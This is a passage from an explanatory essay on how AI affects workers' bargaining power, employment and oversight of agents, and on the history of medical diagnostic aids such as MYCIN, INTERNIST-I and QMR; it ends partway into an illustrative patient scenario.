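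More code does not necessarily mean more research. Grendel1209 (2026), a reader of the November post, pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that lines of code per contributor had risen steeply while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power also limits progress.

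### The person in charge of many agents

By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Someone who directs several agents at once can do more. Managers had the largest proportional gains at the firm that He and colleagues studied, apparently because AI let people who had shipped little code contribute again.

Whether such a person stays in control depends on how the work is arranged. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what its agents produce. Over a six-month period, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Helping the agents keeps researchers more familiar with the work than Bainbridge's idle operators were. As agents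 improve and need less help, their users will become more like those operators and may lose some of the skill that supervising requires.

Pressure from management can reduce people's control over AI agents sooner than improvements in the agents do. The developers studied by He and colleagues did not choose to double their output. The paper mentions that Shopify has made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. At the firm in the study, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers worked about one more day a month. A reviewer with the authority to reject any change has little control if deadlines leave no time to read most of them.

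The evidence that agents are replacing people is weaker. Agents have taken over some tasks, including some of the reviewing and much of the writing, but the number of people acting as reviewers grew, and He and colleagues did not study dismissals. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. If supervision by then means approving results that nobody has time to understand, researchers could keep their jobs but lose most of their influence over the research.

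Companies can prevent some of this. He and colleagues advise them to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Shneiderman has long wanted every such system to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. In Issues in Science and Technology he also asked that people be able to anticipate what automation will do, because they are responsible for the outcome. That would sometimes mean slowing agents down or giving them smaller tasks, as Bainbridge recommended for computers in 1983. A firm that judges its engineers by merged pull requests will see only that fewer changes are merged, because that measure doesn't distinguish carefully reviewed changes from unread ones.

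## Does imitating people cost workers their bargaining power?

The developers who had to double their output would have found it easier to refuse if their employer couldn't have replaced them. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI built to match human abilities will make more and more workers replaceable. He expects such AI to create enormous wealth, but he worries that most people will lose the means to claim a share of it. He calls this AI "human-like", meaning that it can do the tasks people do for pay, whether or not it has a face or a friendly manner.

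### From substitution to lost power

Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that substitute for workers from machines that complement them. An employer needs a worker less once a machine automates the worker's task, but a machine that augments a worker makes the worker's time more valuable. For example, an employer will pay more for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson takes as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries.

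Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power as well as income. Here Brynjolfsson draws on incomplete contracts theory, an economic theory based on the fact that no contract covers every situation. When something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset essential to the business can insist on better pay and a say in the decision. That asset has often been knowledge in someone's head, which nobody else could own. Once a company has put that knowledge into software, the company can own, copy and sell it.

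Economic power then brings political power, which makes the loss hard to reverse. A government could tax a fully automated economy and share out the money. But the people living on those payments would produce nothing that anyone needed, so they would have little leverage if the owners of the machines wanted to stop paying. This is the trap that the paper's title refers to. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but in his account the winners broke that bargain as they grew more powerful.

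The step from losing economic leverage to losing political power is the most speculative part of the argument. Pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Governments that live on oil revenue also depend less on their citizens' work, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared the wealth widely. Losing economic leverage may therefore be most dangerous where political rights are already weak.

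Imitation and substitution are also less closely connected than Brynjolfsson's title suggests. His argument is really about automation, and a machine can automate a job without imitating the worker. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) describes the case of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century American undertaker. He allegedly suspected the local telephone operator, who was married to a rival undertaker, of sending his customers to her husband, so he invented a switch that connected calls automatically. Such switches did not resemble an operator, but they almost eliminated a job that had employed more than 200,000 Americans.

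### Daedalus and the clay pots

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job that existed then, including herding sheep, making clay pots and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from goods that no ancient king could buy. About 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

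The example works only because Daedalus's machines imitate potters and shepherds but not Daedalus himself. A machine that matched human inventors could create new goods too, and AI companies now want to automate research. This weakens Brynjolfsson's claim that automation is worth less. But it makes his worry about bargaining power more serious, because he expects people to move into inventing and producing new things when machines take over the old tasks.

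### Why automation attracts so much effort

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and lawmakers each have their own reasons to favour automation. Philosophers spent decades listing things they said computers would never do, such as playing chess or translating, and engineers responded by building machines that did them. Copying a human ability is also a convenient project for a graduate student, because people have already shown that the ability is possible and useful.

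Managers can easily put a machine into an existing process and measure the saving, while a new product may require them to reorganize the whole company. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson contrasts this kind of automation with Amazon's approach. Jeff Bezos would have cut costs a little if he had just put robot cashiers into bookshops. Instead, Amazon changed how customers find, compare and buy books.

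For lawmakers, the issue is tax. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also owes payroll tax, and its employees pay tax on their wages. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

The difference in total tax does not prove a bias, because the first company's wages are income on top of the same profit. The bias appears when an employer compares a worker with a machine. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most salaries, so an employee with a $100,000 salary costs $107,650. If a machine could do the same work for $105,000 a year (an invented figure), the employer would save money by choosing it, even though the worker would cost less without the tax.

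Brynjolfsson would tax wages and income from capital equally, or even tax wages less. He would also subsidize training, because a company that trains people may lose them to a competitor. He does not want officials to decide which inventions count as augmentation, since most have elements of both augmentation and automation, and the outcome depends on how people use them. He also proposes new benchmarks for researchers to replace the Turing test.

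### When automation opens a job to more people

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, accept that AI researchers often try to automate human tasks but doubt that this must hurt workers. If AI takes over a task that few people can do, it may open a well-paid job to everyone else. They call this outcome a Turing Transformation.

They demonstrate it with a model adapted from one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. A firm needs two tasks in equal amounts:

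Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Y is the firm's output, and y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of task 1 and task 2 done. The smaller amount limits output, as in a taxi ride, which requires both finding the way and driving. Anyone can produce 1 unit of task 2 in an hour, but only skilled workers can do the same for task 1. Every worker has two hours to offer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Number of workers, counting all the skilled ones together as 1 | 3 or 1 |
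| w | What any worker can earn per hour elsewhere | 0.2 |
| x | What an unskilled worker produces per hour at task 1 | Less than w |
| β | Share of output lost when no single person does both tasks | 0.45 |
| c | Cost of the AI per unit of output | 0.2 |

Without AI, the firm hires only skilled workers, because unskilled ones are too slow at task 1 to be worth their pay. A skilled worker spends an hour on each of the two tasks and produces 1 unit. Bargaining sets the worker's pay for the two hours somewhere between 0.4, what the worker could earn elsewhere (2w), and 1, the whole output.

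Now suppose that AI does task 1. Every worker, skilled or not, can spend both hours on task 2. Each would support 2 units of output, but the coordination loss cuts that to 1.1, and the AI costs another 0.22. This leaves 0.88 per worker. If firms compete for workers until they make no profit, the workers get all of it:

total wages = 2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

Total wages are 2.64 when α = 3 and 0.88 when α = 1, compared with at most 1 before AI. So the same automation raises total wages in the industry if unskilled workers can join it, and may lower them if none can. Acemoglu assumed α = 1, while Agrawal and colleagues assume α is greater than 2.

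Each worker gets 0.88 in both cases, so the total is larger only because there are three times as many workers. The two who joined were already earning 0.4 each elsewhere. With that pay included, the three workers together made between 1.2 and 1.8 before, so the rise to 2.64 is smaller than it looks. A skilled worker who had been getting the full 1 loses 0.12, while one who had been getting 0.4 more than doubles their pay.

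When α = 1, the firm would not adopt the AI, because 0.88 is less than the 1 that a skilled worker produces without it. Yet Agrawal and colleagues point out that the employer could still threaten to adopt it, and so push down skilled workers' pay. Workers would then lose bargaining power even though the AI is not used, which supports this part of Brynjolfsson's argument.

The result also depends on who sells the AI. If one company controlled it and raised the price from 0.2 to 0.6, firms with α = 3 would still buy it, but each worker's pay would fall to 0.44, just above the 0.4 they could earn elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues don't settle whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to capture the gains.

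Their main example is taxi driving. London's taxi drivers typically study for three or four years to learn the city's streets. Phone maps automated that skill and left the driving, which most adults can do. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week. But the work did become open to far more people, and taxi drivers' wages fell.

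Agrawal and colleagues add that augmentation can increase inequality. Personal computers came out of Engelbart's tradition of augmenting people, but they raised the pay of highly educated workers and displaced bookkeepers and clerks. "One person's substitute is another's complement," they write, so they would judge a technology by which workers it helps.

This addresses the worry about income better than the one about bargaining power. An Uber driver may earn more than in their previous job and still have little leverage, because millions of others can drive. The gain also lasts only as long as task 2 requires people, and self-driving taxis have begun to automate that too.

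### New tasks and the aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise is worth much in the labour market only if someone needs it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn the guard's job within three days.

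Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Clearly pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: speeds up workers at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | No |
| Capital-augmenting: improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | No |
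| Automating: takes over a task | Robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert people do experts' tasks | Meter that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | No |
| Task-creating: requires work that nobody did before | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |

A better hand tool may not benefit workers, because it can lower the price of their work. Suppose an electric wire stripper lets electricians wire twice as many rooms in a day. If the price of wiring a room falls by a third, they take in more each day, but if it falls by two thirds, they take in less.

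New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not pushed workers' share of income towards zero. But the people who lose the old tasks often do not get the new ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree.

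Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the differences. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct someone with no special training through a repair. Airlines would then have no reason to pay the $79,000 that a typical mechanic earned in 2024. The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant works with a trained mechanic. It analyses photographs and field notes, recommends tests and completes the paperwork, so the mechanic can take on rarer and harder faults. It also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft, and it doesn't take work from anyone because almost nobody does that job yet.

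Agrawal and colleagues could describe the Automator as a Turing Transformation, because it opens a skilled job to people who would otherwise earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues concede this benefit. They concede it for ride-hailing apps too, but refuse to call those apps pro-worker because they reduced drivers' wages. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the newcomers' gains should count for more than the losses of people already in the job.

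The type of technology does not always determine whether workers keep their bargaining power, either. A startup and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest built Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives cleaners advice, such as how to remove a stubborn grease stain, and checks the finished work. Amazon manages, monitors and dismisses some delivery drivers through an app called Flex. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technical difference between the two. They call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its designers want to support the cleaners' independence, but admit they cannot predict whether employers will eventually use it as Amazon uses Flex.

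### Why companies might build the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why the market may fail to supply pro-worker tools, even if these tools make employees more productive. One concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because the company depends on their knowledge. An employer can profit by making such workers replaceable, even if the company produces less as a result.

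Suppose a company earns 100, pays 60 to workers who could earn 40 elsewhere, and keeps 40. New software would lower the company's earnings to 90 but let it hire replaceable workers for 40. The owners would then keep 50, so they buy the software even though it makes the company less productive. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

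Other reasons concern AI developers. The leading companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and startups build what those companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among AI researchers whose highest goal is machines that can surpass people at everything. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu warned at the paper's launch that AI was not heading towards new tasks.

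The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI development goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. They also expect that most expert work won't be fully automated, because AI is too unreliable to act alone. A tool that only advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, but one that replaces the expert has to be right nearly all the time. This argument weakens as agents improve, and OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks without help.

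Their nine policy proposals include equal taxes on labour and equipment, stronger antitrust enforcement and payment for people whose work trains AI. The most practical may be to use government spending on schools and health care. Public insurance programmes paid 43% of American health costs in 2023, so they could, for instance, pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI.

### Making expertise common and making it valuable

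Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, wrote in his newsletter that the proposal annoyed him. He finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Such AI must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce.

Gans, a professor, points out that education also weakens the bargaining power of workers who already have a skill. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, yet people don't conclude that schools are bad for workers. He also compares experts to a monopoly, which makes more profit than competing firms would. Workers may likewise earn more in total when fewer of them have a skill, but that isn't a good reason to keep the others from learning it.

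The objection shows that the price of expertise is a poor measure of how well workers are doing. It is a weaker argument against creating new tasks, because expertise can also become more valuable when more people need it, without anyone keeping others out. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this advantage is temporary, since later versions of AMT Liftoff would let newcomers compete with the first spacecraft mechanics.

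Acemoglu and colleagues are less consistent about levelling. One of their real examples of pro-worker technology is a chatbot that lets delivery riders in China with hearing impairments communicate with customers by text. The riders had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience, and the chatbot closed that gap. But it enables some workers to do a task that others already did, which Acemoglu and colleagues class as ambiguous in their own table. They also want to loosen the licensing rules that stop nurses from doing some of doctors' work. Gans points out that a doctor might not consider that pro-worker.

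Gans also complains that nobody can reliably predict which tools will create new tasks. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let less skilled people teach. He would prefer to start by identifying a harm that market prices don't reflect, as economists did with pollution, and he thinks Acemoglu and colleagues spend too little time on this. The example of the replaceable workers is an attempt to identify such a harm, and it is a better basis for policy than the list of five types.

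Gonçalves criticizes the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and poorly tested. He asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the other way around. Acemoglu and colleagues share some of his doubts. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they paid little because many people had the necessary skills or could quickly learn them. Automation now threatens many of these jobs.

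Brynjolfsson's example shows Amazon augmenting its customers, who gained reviews, a wider choice of books, and the ability to shop at any hour. It provides no evidence about the bargaining power of the people who pack the books, although his argument for augmentation depends on workers' power.

Gonçalves makes a similar point with nineteenth-century knitting frames. The operator of a frame could produce far more cloth than any craftsman, so one could say that the frame augmented the operator. But it also destroyed the livelihoods of several other workers. Gonçalves would rather question an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation, and he asks why people object to automating office work when they often accepted automating factories. Brynjolfsson agrees that, in principle, a society could share the gains. They disagree about whether people could secure their share through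 democratic control of the technology or would need to remain indispensable at work.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson himself. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

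They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

which means that employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised this to 16% in November, but those figures came from a different method that adjusted for changes at individual firms.

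To separate automation from augmentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. For each kind of task, Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands the task over to the model (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). The table shows the change in employment associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, which is a typical difference between occupations.

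| Age of workers | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −8.4% | −1.0% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −4.1% | −0.2% (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.4% |

This pattern fits the first step of the Turing Trap, in which substitutes reduce the demand for labour. It fits the Turing Transformation less well. If AI opened skilled jobs to people without the skill, beginners should have gained the most, but they lost ground while older workers did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, and complements what they learn from experience. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge and little experience. Still, a payroll sample of established, mostly large firms could miss beginners who find work at new, small companies.

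The evidence on bargaining power is weaker. Workers who lose bargaining power would be expected to earn less, but base pay changed little with exposure to AI, even among new employees. This doesn't rule out a loss of bargaining power, because employers may be slow to cut salaries and the pay records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

### Other explanations for the gap

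Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline in young workers' employment. Education is the alternative explanation they find hardest to rule out. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic may have harmed students' learning. Without adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. In their other main sample, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant. This adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI may affect graduates because it can do what they learned in college.

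Another doubt is about timing, since Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that these jobs had boomed during the pandemic. For young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, leaving them about 17 points below their relative position before the pandemic.

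Some economists blame interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Many of the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. Remote work is harder to dismiss. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring in data from online profiles and job advertisements, but little of the link in payroll records.

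The payroll results also may not fully apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster.

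*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into sectors that pay less. This may explain why base pay in the ADP records looks stable. If an employer hires fewer new programmers at the same salary, its records won't show a fall in pay, even though the graduates who take worse jobs elsewhere earn less.

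Reduced hiring may also account for a larger gap among office workers of all ages. A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted (covered in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that companies never made, and names AI only as a possible cause. The size of the estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

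Brynjolfsson wrote mainly about workers who lose leverage over their employers, but people who cannot get hired have no employer to bargain with or strike against. American unemployment insurance generally does not cover someone who has never had a job. Experienced workers may even gain leverage for some years, because companies that train few beginners now will have fewer experienced people to choose from later.

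## How decision aids for experts have been designed

A program that advises an expert and one that replaces an expert may contain the same knowledge. They differ in who defines the problem, who forms an opinion first, and who has to act on the answer. Designers have faced these choices in many fields, but medicine has the longest record. Diagnosis attracted AI researchers early, and a pathologist can often determine afterwards who was right.

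### MYCIN and its rules

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that worked out which bacteria were causing a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. They drew up its several hundred if-then rules with specialists. Under one rule, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative and grows in air, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

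The 0.8 is a certainty factor. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, these factors run from −1 to +1, and negative ones count against a conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them:

combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

A second rule of strength 0.3 would therefore raise 0.8 to 0.86. A later commentary, *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), credits MYCIN with combining if-then rules with numbers in this way, and calls it a forerunner of more rigorous methods for handling uncertainty.

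MYCIN worked backwards from the question of what to treat. It looked for rules that could answer that question, then for rules that could establish whether the conditions of the first rules held. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the physician. The program therefore set the order of the questions, but the physician could interrupt by typing WHY for a fuller explanation of a question, RULE to see the rule behind it, or QA to ask about the decisions so far (*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*). The developers hoped this would persuade doctors to accept the program. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) wrote in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that experts were more likely to accept a program that modelled an expert if it could explain itself.

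MYCIN did well as an imitation of a specialist, but physicians never used it in routine care. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, eight outside specialists rated treatment plans without knowing who or what had produced them. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

### INTERNIST-I and a woman with jaundice

Jack Myers and Harry Pople, at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to build a program to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Myers had a photographic memory and was nationally known for solving cases that other doctors could not. Pople, a computer scientist, analysed how Myers reasoned aloud through difficult cases. Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that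 their first program traced chains of cause and effect, and that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. They replaced it with INTERNIST-I, which used a simpler system of points.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that held profiles of more than 500 diseases, built from about 3,550 findings such as symptoms and test results. For each finding in a disease profile, the developers rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease (its evoking strength) and how often patients with the disease have it (its frequency). They also rated how important it is to explain the finding in any patient (its import). The program turned these ratings into points for or against each disease.

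| Rating | Patient has the finding and the disease explains it (evoking strength) | Patient lacks a finding the disease can cause (frequency) | Patient has a finding the disease does not explain (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

One of their examples is a woman over 55 whose case the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. She had jaundice, a swollen abdomen and an enlarged liver. The user entered 50 findings she had and 15 she did not. Alcoholic hepatitis gained 4 points for her jaundice, 4 for her red palms and 10 for the spider-shaped blood vessels on her skin. But it lost 15 because she had no history of alcoholism and another 15 because she had no fever, so these five findings alone left it at −12.

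After scoring every candidate, the program identified the leading disease's rivals. Two diseases were rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. This kept the program from treating a liver disease and an unrelated thyroid disease as alternatives when the patient might have both. It accepted the leading disease if it had no rival or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease. Otherwise it asked more questions, starting with the patient's history and physical examination and leaving expensive or risky tests for later.

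The program's leading diagnoses for the woman were chronic active hepatitis, a lasting inflammation of the liver, and primary biliary cirrhosis, which slowly destroys the small bile ducts. The program asked about her cholesterol, which the published case did not give, and about fatty deposits in her skin and target-shaped red blood cells, which she did not have. It then diagnosed chronic active hepatitis, set aside the findings that hepatitis explained, and started again on the rest. It next diagnosed the fluid in her abdomen and a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause.

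Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 published cases with 43 major diagnoses. It got 25 right, including those it ranked first only tentatively. The hospital's clinicians got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print got 35. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers left out 23 cases with diagnoses that its knowledge base did not yet cover. The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough to use on patients.

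The program's most common fault was explaining findings incorrectly. Once it had accepted a disease, it treated every matching finding as explained, and it could not reverse a conclusion. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to the brain disturbance, although low potassium can contribute to that disturbance and needed a separate explanation.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the poor acceptance of such programs partly on an overambitious idea of their purpose. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, a physician would give the machine the patient's details, answer its questions and receive a diagnosis. Shortliffe (1991), the creator of MYCIN, agreed with this criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*. He wrote that the model made no use of physicians' special skill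 at observing patients and gave them too little control over the exchange to choose how the program's knowledge could best help with a particular case.

INTERNIST-I was also slow to use. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes because the user had to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary, type everything in and then watch the program work through the case. As Miller points out, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and most want help with one part of it.

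Miller and his colleagues therefore rebuilt the program as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which physicians could consult piece by piece on an office computer. It offered help at three levels. The first worked like an electronic textbook, listing, for example, the diseases that resemble acute gout. The second combined a few findings. Given fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. A physician could also name a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to check next. The third level kept the full consultation.

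QMR changed the physician's role but did not need new medical knowledge. Myers had insisted on taking the disease profiles from published studies and keeping them separate from the diagnostic program, so his team could reuse them in the redesign.

Because QMR gave doctors more control, it also gave them more to learn. When the team demonstrated it to doctors, many expected functions it did not have and overlooked ones it did. An hour's lecture was not enough, and those who became long-term users had typically tried QMR on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. A company later sold QMR, and Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers did not get this kind of training. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) conceded that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but added that diagnostic systems in general, many of them simple, had spread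 widely.

### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, a researcher at the engineering company Westinghouse, had already explained why oracles would disappoint their users. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagined a computer consultant designed only to give answers that were usually correct. Such a design leaves the person to collect data for the machine and carry out its solution, in effect using "the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

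The machine then controls the exchange. Woods compared this with studies of people who sought advice from computer specialists. In unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser demanded particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the person had. Good advisers helped people work out what the problem was and could answer questions such as what would happen if they tried something else.

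Woods also noticed that the person remains responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's answer. Someone who would be severely blamed for overruling a correct machine may never overrule it, while someone else may look for reasons to ignore it altogether. By contrast, when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, the specialist usually takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

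The hardest part of this role is filtering out the machine's bad answers, with little help from the machine. In an invented example, a program is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician corrects half of its ten mistakes, but also doubts one in ten of its correct answers and replaces them with wrong ones. This fixes five cases and spoils nine, leaving 86 right, fewer than the program would get alone. To filter well, a person needs the ability to tell good answers from bad ones and a sensible threshold for intervening. The ability fades if the machine does all the reasoning. Explanations might help, but Woods had met commercial developers who worried that competitors could use them to copy the system.

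He proposed judging a design by how well the person and the machine perform together. Each would have partial and overlapping expertise, and the machine would give warnings and reminders and point out likely consequences while the person worked on the problem. The proposal depends on the person still having something to add, which is less certain now than it was in 1985.

### Eyeglasses for thinking

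Kenneth Ford, Patrick Hayes and colleagues named this kind of tool in *Cognitive Orthoses* (2015). An orthosis corrects or amplifies an ability a person has, as eyeglasses do for sight, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing one, as a wooden leg does. They observe that glasses are extremely useful but would never pass a Turing test for being an eye. Ford and Hayes had attacked the Turing test twenty years earlier.

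They argue that how well either device performs depends more on fit than on any other feature. Some tools fit nearly everyone, while others, like prescription lenses, need adjusting to the individual. The same diagnostic program could therefore be an orthosis for a liver specialist who wants to check a detail and a prosthesis for a nurse who has never studied liver disease. Both may gain from it, so the distinction between orthosis and prosthesis does not separate tools that empower people from tools that don't. The distinction is more useful for predicting what happens when the tool fails, because the specialist can carry on without it and the nurse cannot.

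In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) define a cognitive extender partly by the loss of its benefit when it is taken away. If the person is then worse off than before having it, they call the result atrophy. Suppose a physician gets 75% of cases right, rises to 85% with a program and, after a year, gets only 70% right without it (again, invented figures). The program is still an extender, but the physician has lost some skill through using it.

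### Four aids for one patient

The case of the woman from 1969 can illustrate how four kinds of aid differ. The medical findings below come from the published case, but the rest of the scene is imaginary. Physicians would now call her two possible diseases autoimmune hepatitis (the form of chronic active hepatitis that best fits her) and primary biliary cholangitis. They treat the first with steroids and the second with a bile acid, so her treatment depends on the diagnosis. Suppose her physician leans towards primary biliary cholangitis.

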